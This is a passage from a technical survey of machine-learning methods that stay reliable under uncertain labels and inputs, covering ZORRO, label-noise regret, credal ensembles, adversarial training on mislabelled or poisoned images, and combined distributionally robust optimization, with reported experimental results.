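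The final zonotope is guaranteed to contain the best-fitting model for every possible world. This guarantee applies to linear regression with a ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights. The penalty sometimes has to exceed a minimum, though that minimum was zero for most of the real datasets Zhu and colleagues examined. The zonotope may also contain models that fit no possible world. A narrow range of predictions therefore proves that the data errors hardly affect them, but a wide range may come from the approximation.

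Zhu and colleagues compared ZORRO with Meyer and colleagues' interval method on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. They made some training labels uncertain and counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the label range for cars, or 0.8% for insurance. ZORRO consistently confirmed more predictions as robust. With larger label errors, the interval method failed to confirm robustness for most test cases, while ZORRO still confirmed it for all of them.

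However, the comparison used only the box. When only labels are uncertain, Meyer and colleagues' exact method would give the same ranges as ZORRO, because the zonotope is exact unless features are uncertain too. The zonotope has the advantage that one calculation serves every new case, but someone has to specify which labels are uncertain, whereas Meyer and colleagues' method needs only the maximum number of uncertain labels.

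ZORRO's larger contribution is that it can handle uncertain features. When Zhu and colleagues made the cars' weights uncertain instead of the labels, ZORRO confirmed fewer predictions for errors of similar size, which they attribute mainly to the approximation. Where they could check every possible world, ZORRO's range for the loss was close to the true range for small errors and became looser as the errors grew.

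The method can also handle missing values by letting each one take any value in its column's range. In a test that estimated a treatment's effect, filling the gaps with values from similar records sometimes gave an effect with the wrong sign. ZORRO's range of possible effects is much less precise than a single estimate, but it contains the effect that the complete data would have given.

### A lottery of mistakes

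Correcting the loss with a transition matrix can restore a model's average accuracy, but it does not show whose labels were wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill, and a hospital records 40% of the ill patients as healthy and makes no other errors. Of the 70 patients with a "healthy" label, 20 are ill. Nobody can tell which 20, so all 70 are subject to uncertainty about their labels. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a lottery of mistakes.

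They measure its effects with regret, the share of predictions that look correct when they are wrong, or wrong when they are correct, because the recorded label is misleading. They took five clinical datasets, treated the existing labels as true and flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones. Then they trained logistic regression models with and without a corrected loss. The table shows results on the training patients for three of the datasets, with 40% of positive labels flipped.

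| | Cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | Lung cancer | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, no correction | 34.9% | 43.0% | 33.2% |
| Wrong predictions, corrected | 20.1% | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| Regret, with or without correction | 19.8% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Mistakes that look correct, no correction | 18.8% | 23.4% | 17.3% |
| Mistakes that look correct, corrected | 5.5% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Patients in the lottery | 69.8% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

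Correction removed between a quarter and almost half of the wrong predictions but left regret unchanged. The unchanged regret doesn't count against correction, because it follows almost directly from the definition of regret. With two classes, a flipped label changes whether a prediction looks correct, whatever the model predicts. Regret therefore equals the share of flipped labels, and no training method could reduce it.

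The mistakes that look correct are more informative. Correction reduced them considerably, but they still affected about one in nine patients in the lung cancer data. The lottery also affects many patients even when errors are rare. With 5% of positive labels flipped, only 2.5% of the lung cancer labels were wrong, but 52.7% of patients had a label that might have been wrong.

To find the predictions most at risk, Nagaraj and colleagues sample possible versions of the true labels. They flip each label at random with the probability that it is wrong, which is 20 in 70 for a "healthy" label in the example of 100 patients. They discard any draw whose flip rate is more than 10% away from the expected rate and train a model on each draw they keep. A patient's ambiguity is the share of these models whose prediction differs from the patient's label in the draw used to train that model.

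ZORRO covers every possible world, including extremely unlikely ones, while this method is limited to typical worlds and gives no guarantee about the rest. This method also requires the correct noise rates, which Nagaraj and colleagues knew because they had added the noise themselves.

### Abstaining, reporting a range and preparing for the worst

A hospital can use a set of models to decide when not to rely on a prediction. With 20% of positive labels flipped in the shock data, Nagaraj and colleagues withheld the 40% of predictions with the highest ambiguity. The error on the rest was 6.6% lower than when they withheld the model's least confident predictions. But calculating ambiguity requires a recorded label, even a noisy one, which new patients often don't have.

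Measuring disagreement among the models does not require a label. Nagaraj and colleagues used this disagreement to predict which of 992 laboratory experiments would find DNA segments that regulate genes. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement gave a 10.7% higher success rate than skipping those with the lowest predicted confidence.

Detavernier and De Bock also abstain from unreliable predictions, but they rank predictions by how much model error each could withstand. On a solar flare dataset, accuracy averaged over all possible rejection rates was 89.3% with this ranking and 86.0% with a ranking by the entropy of the class probabilities. On census data, ranking by entropy did better, 93.0% to 90.7%. A weighted combination of the two rankings was the best or close to it on most datasets.

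There is no need to abstain if the range itself is useful. A forecast of 2.4 to 3.6 may be enough if the decision would be the same anywhere in that range. Meyer and colleagues also consider giving each person the most favourable result in the range predicted for them, but point out that this rarely works when loans or jobs are limited.

Someone who needs a single model can choose the one with the lowest worst-case loss over the possible worlds. This is min–max training in which the uncertainty set consists of whole datasets. In the regression with an uncertain label, a slope of 1 has a total squared error of at most 0.25. A slope of 1.2 fits well if $y=2.5$, but its error is 0.85 if $y=1.5$. Zhu and colleagues used ZORRO to choose a ridge penalty this way. A small penalty, such as 0.02 or 0.025, generally gave a lower worst-case loss than no penalty. Larger penalties made more predictions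 robust by pulling all the possible models towards zero.

### Credal ensembles

For deep networks, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train several models on the assumption that future data may differ from the training data. Their method, CreDRO, varies how large a difference each network is trained to handle. A network with setting $\delta$ is trained only on the fraction $\delta$ of each batch with the highest losses. This approximates DRO over all reweightings of the data in which no example counts more than $1/\delta$ times as much as usual. With five networks, the default settings are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, where $\delta = 1$ is ordinary training.

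CreDRO then takes the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each class. All probability distributions within these limits form a credal set. If three networks put the probability of glioma at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the set covers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. CreDRO measures the uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, here $0.673-0.325=0.348$.

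Oddly, this measure is only 0.082 for a range of 0.3 to 0.7, even though that range is wider and the networks disagree about the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure the uncertainty of a credal set is still an open question.

They tested whether the measure could separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, an ordinary ensemble of 20 networks scored 90.6%. Using probability ranges with ordinary networks raised this to 91.6%, and CreDRO reached 92.5%, so the ranges and the training each contributed about half of the gain. CreDRO's averaged predictions were also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 96.4% compared with 95.7%.

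The assumed size of the shift hardly affected the score. With five networks, the CIFAR-100 score stayed between 91.2% and 91.4% as the lowest setting rose from 0.5 to 0.9. This makes CreDRO easy to use, but it casts some doubt on the explanation that the networks do well because they are trained for different degrees of shift.

Training on high-loss examples is risky when labels are wrong. With 20% wrong labels, CreDRO's score on the same test fell to 83.6%, still above the 81.7% from ordinary networks with probability ranges. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels produce erratic losses, so mislabelled examples rarely dominate the selection for long. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of sample selection, which discards high-loss examples.

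In a more realistic test, the networks classified tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those used for the training data. CreDRO's accuracy rose as it rejected the most uncertain images. An earlier credal method, which trains every network for the same degree of shift, became less accurate as it rejected more images.

*Learning Credal Ensembles* does not trace particular data errors, and its ranges are not guaranteed to contain the predictions of a model trained on correct data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reduces CreDRO's ranges to a single probability distribution for decisions that need one.

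### Guarantees for neural networks

The guarantees from ZORRO and Meyer and colleagues apply only to linear models. Meyer and colleagues note that a neural network can often be treated as an encoder followed by a linear layer. Their method could then cover the last layer, if the errors did not affect the encoder's training. Nagaraj and colleagues' sampling works with neural networks but needs a new training run for each possible world.

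*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for whole networks by carrying an interval for every weight through each training step. The method covers making small changes to features and labels, removing examples, and replacing examples with arbitrary ones. For replacements, training has to cap each example's gradient, because otherwise one extreme example could move the weights without limit. The calculation typically adds less than twice the time of ordinary training.

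The intervals can become much wider than the true range. In the regression with an uncertain label, three gradient steps from zero give slopes between 0.7 and 1.05, but interval arithmetic gives 0.4 to 1.35. After ten steps, the interval is 22.7 wide, while the true range is 0.4 wide. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the slope and its gradient as unrelated, although a higher slope leads to a larger downward correction.

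Sosnin and colleagues also allow the worst examples to differ from one weight to the next, which widens the intervals further. They found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that guarantees were weaker for classification with many classes than for regression or two-class problems. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), which builds on the method, describes interval bounds as valid but generally loose. Sosnin and colleagues also give an exact formulation as a mixed-integer program, but solving such programs is NP-hard in general.

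## Inputs and labels together: adversarial training on mislabelled data

Most methods so far treat wrong inputs and wrong labels as separate problems. Adversarial training connects them, because an altered image may no longer match its original label.

### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training introduces label noise because it copies each image's label to its attacked version. Suppose 100 training images clearly show cats, and the attack makes each one so ambiguous that it deserves the label "cat" with a probability of only 90%. If people relabelled the attacked images, about ten would get another label, but adversarial training still labels all 100 "cat". Dong and colleagues count this as label noise of at least 10%, even though every original label was correct. In a later study with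 human viewers by Bartoldson and colleagues, roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, which supports the premise that attacks can change which label is appropriate.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the share of wrong labels when images can change by up to $\epsilon$. Apart from sampling error, the limit is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

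Here $q$ is the average probability that an unaltered image's label is correct, $L$ bounds how fast this probability changes between nearby images, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the probability's smallest and largest curvatures. For small changes to the images, the limit rises with the size of the change and with the ambiguity of the original images. But the proof requires positive curvature in every direction. This fails at any image that is a clearer example of its label than all nearby images, because the probability peaks there, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

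Label noise of this kind could explain robust overfitting. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so robust accuracy on test images would rise and then fall. To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then used ordinary training on the attacked images without changing them further. The network clearly overfitted when the changes were as large as 16/255. It did not overfit on unaltered images or on images with Gaussian noise of size 80/255, so altering the inputs is not enough to cause the problem. In adversarial training itself, overfitting depended on the size of the changes and on how clear the original images were, as the theorem suggests.

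A larger network's robust test error also fell a second time after about 1,000 passes through the data. Researchers had seen this pattern, called double descent, in ordinary training, where it often required many wrong labels.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) complicates the explanation. In its main test, the "unlearnable" training images had random labels and the rest had correct ones. Robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did when all labels were correct, so the network seems to memorise these images whatever their labels are. Perhaps the attack removes any basis for the labels, as Dong and colleagues would expect. But the images may instead be too hard for the network, in which case better labels would not address the cause.

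Yu and colleagues blamed robust overfitting on low-loss images. Their finding may overlap with the seemingly opposite one about hard images, because a hard image has a low loss once the network has memorised it. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the share of CIFAR-10 training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% late in adversarial training.

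### Softer labels for attacked images

Dong and colleagues replace the copied label with the predictions of a network already trained adversarially. Suppose this network gives an attacked cat image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog. The method first divides the network's scores by a temperature $T$, which makes the prediction less confident. With $T=1.47$, the probability of "cat" falls to 82%. The method then mixes the result with the original label. If the prediction counts for 80% and the label for 20%, the new target is 85% cat.

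The temperature and the mixing share are set to the values that best predict the labels of attacked validation images. Earlier work used the same kind of soft label with fixed values. The table shows the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255.

| Dataset | Labels | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 47.35% | 41.42% |
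| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fixed values | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fitted values | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fixed values | 25.77% | 23.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fitted values | 26.36% | 26.24% |

Fitted soft labels almost eliminate robust overfitting, and the attack is strong enough to make the result credible. However, the gain over the best network with copied labels is less than two points on both datasets. The result also does not prove that label noise causes the overfitting, since adversarial weight perturbation prevents most of it without changing the labels.

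### Ambiguous images and the errors of robust models

Some images are ambiguous before anyone attacks them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measure this with people's votes. If $h_k$ is the share of people who choose class $k$ and $y$ is the recorded label, the image's label uncertainty is

$$1-h_y+\max_{k\ne y}h_k$$

An image labelled "cat" scores 0.09 if 95% of people say cat and 4% say dog. An even split between the two scores 1, and a unanimous vote for dog scores 2, which means the recorded label is wrong.

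They applied the measure to CIFAR-10H, a set of human votes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. For robust models from RobustBench, each model's misclassified images had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with an average below 0.1 for all test images. Randomly chosen sets of images also scored lower than the misclassified images.

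Zhang and Evans use this to estimate how robust any model could be. An attack succeeds if it moves an image into a region that the model misclassifies, so a model with some errors is most robust when few images lie near those regions. They estimate that a model with at least 8% error can reach at most about 90% robust accuracy for changes of 8/255 if the errors can lie anywhere. The limit falls to about 82% if the misclassified images must be as ambiguous as those that existing models misclassify. The best model at the time reached 66%, and the current record is 75.28%.

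This ceiling is not firm, because a future model might make different errors, and the heuristic search over arrangements of errors might not find the best one.

Ambiguity also explains only a small part of the failures under attack. When Zhang and Evans let one robust model abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. That is close to the largest gain possible from excluding so few images, but the model still failed on about 40% of the rest. A deployed model would also have no human votes to show which new images are ambiguous.

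### Do wrong labels do more harm under adversarial training?

When a network memorises a mislabelled image, it assigns the wrong class to a small region around that image, and an attacker can move nearby images into that region. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) demonstrates the effect with ordinary training on a two-class handwritten-digit dataset. The more label noise the network fitted, the more vulnerable it became to attack. Stopping training early reduced both memorisation and vulnerability.

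Sources disagree on whether adversarial training helps when labels are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that it makes networks robust to label noise. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, argues that it amplifies the harm from wrong labels, and reports that training on noisy labels generated by software did not converge.

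The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows how both could be right. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the classifier gives to the class opposite its label. An attack of 0.2 per pixel raises this probability from 0.18 to 0.29 for a correctly labelled example with margin 1.5, an increase of 58%. For a mislabelled example with margin −1.5, it rises from 0.82 to 0.89, or 9%. Correctly labelled examples therefore gain influence relative to mislabelled ones, much as they do under sharpness-aware minimisation. But once the network fits a wrong label, adversarial training makes it predict the wrong class for every image in the ball around that example.

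The survey also describes a way to find wrong labels by counting the projected gradient steps an attack needs to make the classifier's prediction differ from the label. With steps of 0.15 and no limit on the total change, the attack succeeds on the correctly labelled example at the fourth step. The mislabelled example needs no steps because the classifier's prediction already differs from its label. However, a correctly labelled image close to the decision boundary also needs few steps, so a low count may indicate a hard image rather than a wrong label.

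### Blurred images with wrong labels

Data collected from the web includes poor images and wrong labels. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based Reliable Learning under Dual Noises*, train an ensemble of five networks and apply two filters to its average prediction. The first filter rejects a label if the ensemble gives it a very low probability, as when an image is labelled "tiger" but the ensemble gives "lion" 90%. If a badly blurred image gets no more than 20% for any class, the second filter rejects it.

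The method keeps rejected examples and trains the five networks to make the same predictions on them, without specifying a class. The penalty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero when all the networks predict the same probabilities.

For the main test, Cui and colleagues applied blur, fog or changes in contrast to CIFAR-100 images and replaced some labels at random. The table shows the highest validation accuracy reached during training. M-DYR is an existing method for handling wrong labels, also run here with five networks.

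| Training | 30% of images altered | Plus 20% wrong labels | Plus 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 73.62% | 57.84% | 47.76% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 77.07% | 66.50% | 54.90% |
| M-DYR | 75.11% | 72.38% | 64.07% |
| Label filter only | 77.01% | 71.05% | 63.04% |
| Both filters | 77.92% | 72.78% | 66.61% |

Using both filters beats M-DYR by only 0.4 points with 20% wrong labels and by 2.5 with 40%. Adding the image filter to the label filter gains 1.7 and 3.6 points. At the settings tested, however, the image filter rejected only the 2% to 6% of images with the lowest confidence, far fewer than the 30% that were altered. On 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with real errors, the method reached 76.7%, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 72.4% for M-DYR.

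The comparison includes no competing method designed for poor-quality images. Cui and colleagues considered cleaning the images before using M-DYR, but found that existing tools could not restore images that were blurred throughout. They also did not attack the images, so the results do not measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

### Poisoned images with wrong labels

An attacker can poison training images with changes too slight for people to notice, so that the trained model fails on unaltered images. For example, if every cat image contains the same faint pattern, the network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the cat. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of poisoning combined with wrong labels.

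Their method, ERAT, scores each example by the squared distance between the network's prediction and the recorded label. It keeps the labels of low-scoring examples, balancing the number kept across classes, and treats the other images as unlabelled. It then attacks all the images and trains the network to predict the kept label or, for unlabelled images, the network's own prediction on a mildly altered copy. Each attack limits either the largest change to any pixel value or the Euclidean size of the whole change, and the choice between the two is random.

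The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when 60% of the training labels are wrong at random. In the first column, a generator creates a different change for each image. In the second, all images in a class share a pattern that makes them very easy to learn. In the third, each change makes an image resemble another class. MSPL is an earlier method for both kinds of error, but it has to know the type in advance.

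| Method | Designed for | Separate changes | Shared patterns | Resembling another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Neither | 13.0% | 15.7% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial training | Inputs | 61.4% | 28.8% | 61.9% |
| DivideMix | Labels | 22.6% | 16.2% | 71.0% |
| UNICON | Labels | 45.9% | 23.2% | 82.1% |
| MSPL | Both | 78.3% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
| ERAT | Both | 85.0% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| ERAT without adversarial training | Labels | 38.6% | 19.8% | 66.2% |
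| ERAT without selecting labels | Inputs | 48.7% | 8.5% | 55.7% |

ERAT needs both parts, and methods that address only one kind of error often fail badly when the other is present. However, on CIFAR-100 with shared patterns and the same label noise, ERAT scored 36.8%, below MSPL's 44.6%.

The attacks in these tests suited ERAT because it trained against changes with the same two kinds of limit as the poison and, by default, the same size. When it trained only against changes of limited Euclidean size, its accuracy in the first column fell to 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of change and that they assumed the image and label errors were independent. They used AutoAttack to create one of the poisons for the training images, but did not attack the trained networks, so ERAT's robust accuracy is unknown.

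### rSDNet: one loss for both

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, propose a simpler approach, which is to change only the loss. Their family of losses has two settings, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. With $\beta=0$ and $\lambda=-0.5$, the loss is

$$4\,\big(1-\sqrt{p_y}\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability given to the recorded label. Raising the label's score reduces this loss at a rate of $2\sqrt{p_y}\,(1-p_y)$, compared with $1-p_y$ for cross-entropy. If the network gives the label a probability of 1%, the rates are 0.20 and 0.99, so a surprising label has about a fifth of its usual influence. That is still ten times its influence under the mean absolute error.

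With $\beta=0$, these losses equal the older generalised cross-entropy losses, up to a constant factor. None of the permitted losses is symmetric, so uniform noise can change which model is best. Jana and Ghosh prove an upper bound on the harm. For ten classes, this bound rises from zero without noise to infinity as the share of wrong labels approaches 90%.

rSDNet performs well when labels are wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, with 50% of labels wrong, rSDNet with $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=-0.8$ scored 84.4%, against 83.4% for the better of two versions of generalised cross-entropy and 62% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with the same share of wrong labels, this rSDNet setting scored 44.8%, against 40.7% for generalised cross-entropy. On clean labels, it scored about two percentage points below cross-entropy on both datasets. Other settings can be unstable.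 With $\lambda=-1$ instead, CIFAR-10 accuracy was lower with 10% wrong labels (36.9%) than with 40% (53.9%).

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Jana and Ghosh attacked a separate small network trained on handwritten digits and used the altered images to train and test other networks. They did not test attacks on the trained network itself, which would be more dangerous. Ordinary cross-entropy scored 99.49% on images altered by projected gradient attacks, which left almost no room for improvement, and the best rSDNet setting scored 99.58%. After training on the altered images, cross-entropy scored 65.2% on unaltered digits, more than any rSDNet setting in the results table, although the paper's text reports a slight gain for one setting.

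Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, every method had the same accuracy on altered and unaltered digits, probably because the attack changed the images too little to matter. Jana and Ghosh also did not combine attacks with wrong labels. Their theory for inputs covers a tiny share of outlying training examples, not attacks on a trained network.

### Hard examples and wrong labels look alike

A loss that depends only on the predicted probabilities has the same value whether a label is improbable because it is wrong or because an attack has made the image hard to recognise. If the network gives a label a probability of 4%, the square-root loss reduces the example's influence to 40% of its value under cross-entropy. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the image has been attacked, the network learns less from the kind of image that adversarial training is meant to provide.

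Low probabilities are also normal in adversarial training. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* reports that the average probability of the correct class was still only about 0.4 at the end of training with Yu and colleagues' method, which raises the loss of images that the network already fits well. Sample selection for wrong labels instead keeps low-loss images and rejects high-loss ones. Applying both rules to the same losses would raise the loss of the easy images and discard the hard ones.

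ERAT's results show that selection can fail badly even without a conflict over attacked images. When label errors depended on the image, one class received 27,634 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Selection without class balancing then favoured that class, and accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. ERAT avoids part of the conflict with adversarial training by judging each label on the image in the dataset, before its own attack makes the image harder to classify.

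Soft labels are another possible compromise, because they reduce confidence in a label without discarding the example. Dong and colleagues tested their soft labels against AutoAttack, but only with training labels they assumed to be correct. If many labels were wrong, the network that supplies the soft labels would learn from those errors too.

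## Combining methods in one training procedure

A hospital that collects scans from several clinics may have blurred images, wrong diagnoses and too few examples at once. It could use a separate method for each problem, but some combinations add nothing and others may conflict. To compare combinations, researchers describe all three problems as changes to the data distribution.

### Distributionally robust optimization

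A data distribution gives a probability to every possible pair of input and label. Ordinary training uses the empirical distribution, in which each of the $n$ recorded examples has probability $1/n$ and everything else has probability zero. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers a whole set $\mathcal U$ of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

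$$\min_w\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big]$$

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with given statistics, such as a particular mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these statistics, so the sets always include implausible ones, no matter how much data there is. Since the 2010s, researchers have often used the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the empirical one. They can shrink this set as they collect more data.

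The choice of distance determines which errors the set covers. Suppose 5 of 100 scans come from a rural clinic. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst distribution might give those five scans more weight, but Chen and Paschalidis point out that in the usual formulation this distribution cannot include a scan missing from the data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein set can contain distributions that include a blurred scan nobody has recorded.

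Adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein DRO that limits how far each input can move. The standard Wasserstein distance limits the average movement, so with two examples and a limit of 0.2, the worst case could move one example by 0.4 and leave the other unchanged.

### A reference, a set and a rule

Hanselle and colleagues describe a robust method by three choices. The first is the reference distribution, which is the data as recorded or an altered version of them. The second is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions to consider around that reference. The third is the rule that turns the set into one training loss, usually by taking the worst or best case.

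Two of the methods they include alter the reference distribution by creating new examples. Vicinal training spreads each example over its neighbourhood, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to the input. Mixup blends two examples and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda=0.7$, a glioma scan and a meningioma scan become a blended image with the label "70% glioma, 30% meningioma". Training draws a new $\lambda$ at random for each blend.

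| Method | Reference distribution | Changes considered | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicinal training | Examples spread over their neighbourhoods | None | Not needed |
| Mixup | Blends of pairs | None | Not needed |
| Label smoothing | Examples with softened labels | None | Not needed |
| Label relaxation | Recorded data | Part of each label's probability moves to other classes | Best case |
| Wasserstein DRO | Recorded data | Distributions within a Wasserstein distance | Worst case |
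| Group DRO | Recorded data | Known groups gain or lose weight | Worst case |

Methods in the table could also be combined, for example by using Wasserstein DRO around a Mixup reference distribution. The rule can differ between inputs, labels and example weights, so a trainer can prepare for the worst input changes while assuming the best case for doubtful labels. This fits the first section's argument that errors arising in use should be treated as worst cases, and errors already in the training data as best cases.

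### Four stages of training

Finding the worst distribution exactly is usually too hard, so Hanselle and colleagues approximate it in four stages for each batch of examples. A trainer can switch off any stage.

1. Vicinal noise, Mixup or both create the reference examples.
2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each input. Hanselle and colleagues call this stage Wasserstein DRO, but it limits every input separately, so in practice it is adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean distance.
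3. The labels change. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the recorded label is the class with 0.7. The ordinary loss is 0.357. If a tenth of the label's probability is in doubt, the loss is 0.116 with label relaxation, 0.479 with label smoothing and 0.621 in the worst case, which moves the whole tenth to the least likely class.
4. The examples in the batch receive new weights through a KL tilt. The worst-case version replaces the average loss with

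$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives high losses more influence. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 and $\tau=1$, the result is 1.23 instead of the average, 0.9, and the example with the highest loss receives 72% of the weight in the training update. The best-case version gives 0.65 and reduces that example's weight to 9%.

The fourth stage raises the problem from the previous section, that an example with a high loss may be mislabelled or merely rare. Hanselle and colleagues used validation data to choose between the worst-case and best-case versions. On images with clean labels, they chose the worst case in all 16 combinations that used this stage. On human preference data, where many labels are wrong or disputed, they chose the best case more often. Both results agree with the theory, although the preference result rests on only a few selections.

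### When a combination adds nothing

Hanselle and colleagues call a combination redundant if adjusting one of its methods alone would give the same model. They work this out for linear models with an intercept, trained on squared error.

In this setting, Mixup alone has no effect on the best model. The error on a blended example is the same blend of the two original errors, and the Mixup loss works out as

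$$(1-2c)\cdot\text{ordinary loss}\;+\;2c\cdot(\text{average error})^2$$

where $c$ is the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The best ordinary model already has an average error of zero because of its intercept, so it minimises both terms.

Combining Mixup with vicinal noise only changes the effective strength of the noise. Gaussian noise adds a penalty on squared coefficients, as in the first section. If $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $c=1/6$ and Mixup shrinks the ordinary loss by a third but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty counts 1.5 times as much relative to the loss. Multiplying the noise variance by 1.5 without Mixup would give the same model. Mixup also adds nothing to label smoothing here.

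Label smoothing and vicinal noise together produce models that neither produces alone. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, noise with variance 1 multiplies their coefficients by $4/(4+1)=0.8$ and $1/(1+1)=0.5$. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, smoothing with strength 0.1 multiplies both coefficients by 0.9, so the combination multiplies them by 0.72 and 0.45. Noise alone would need a variance of 1.56 to produce 0.72 and 1.22 to produce 0.45, so no single noise level gives both. Smoothing alone can't give both either, because it shrinks the two coefficients by the same factor.

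These results can fail for other models. Suppose we fit a curve of the form $b+wx^2$ to the examples $(-1,\,1)$, $(0,\,0)$ and $(1,\,1)$. Ordinary training finds $x^2$, which fits them perfectly. But when Mixup blends the outer two examples equally, it creates an example with input 0 and target 1. This contradicts the real example at 0, so Mixup leads to a different curve.

Changing the loss can have the same effect. Suppose a quarter of the examples at $x=-1$ and three quarters of those at $x=1$ are positive. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve through both shares, which gives 0.634 at $x=0.5$. The average Mixup target lies on a straight line between the two shares and is 0.625 there, so Mixup pushes the fit towards a flatter curve. Deep networks are not linear and usually do not use a squared loss, so only experiments can show which combinations are worthwhile for them.

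### Corrupted images and shifted preferences

Hanselle and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixel noise. The results depended heavily on which validation images they used to choose the methods and their strengths. The table shows test errors when they used uncorrupted images, images with corruptions from groups other than the one tested, and images with the tested corruptions.

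| Training | Chosen on undamaged images | Chosen on other corruptions | Chosen on the tested corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Vicinal | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| KL tilt | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
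| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

The middle column shows the most realistic case, because a developer may have some damaged images but not every kind the model will be used on. In that case, combining methods lowered the error from 16.7% to 14.8%. It also reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.1% to 2.4%.

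The combination chosen on undamaged validation images had an error of 24.0%, although Wasserstein DRO alone would have reached 19.5%. Choosing on undamaged images did the most harm when the tested group was pixel noise. In three repetitions, the resulting error was 36% to 49%, compared with 20% to 24% for the combination chosen on other corruptions. Finding suitable validation data may therefore matter more than adding another method.

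The gains stopped at about three methods. When Hanselle and colleagues used the strengths that worked best on undamaged images, the lowest error was 20.8% with one method, 17.3% with two, 15.7% with three, 15.8% with four and 16.3% with all five. The best three were Mixup, Wasserstein DRO and label smoothing. Errors varied by up to 0.4 points between repeated runs, so the differences beyond three methods are too small to rank, but they don't justify the extra complexity.

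No single method helped with every corruption. Wasserstein DRO reduced the error on 15 types but raised it by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast and by 2.6 points on fog. It also lengthened each pass through the data from 7 seconds to 25.

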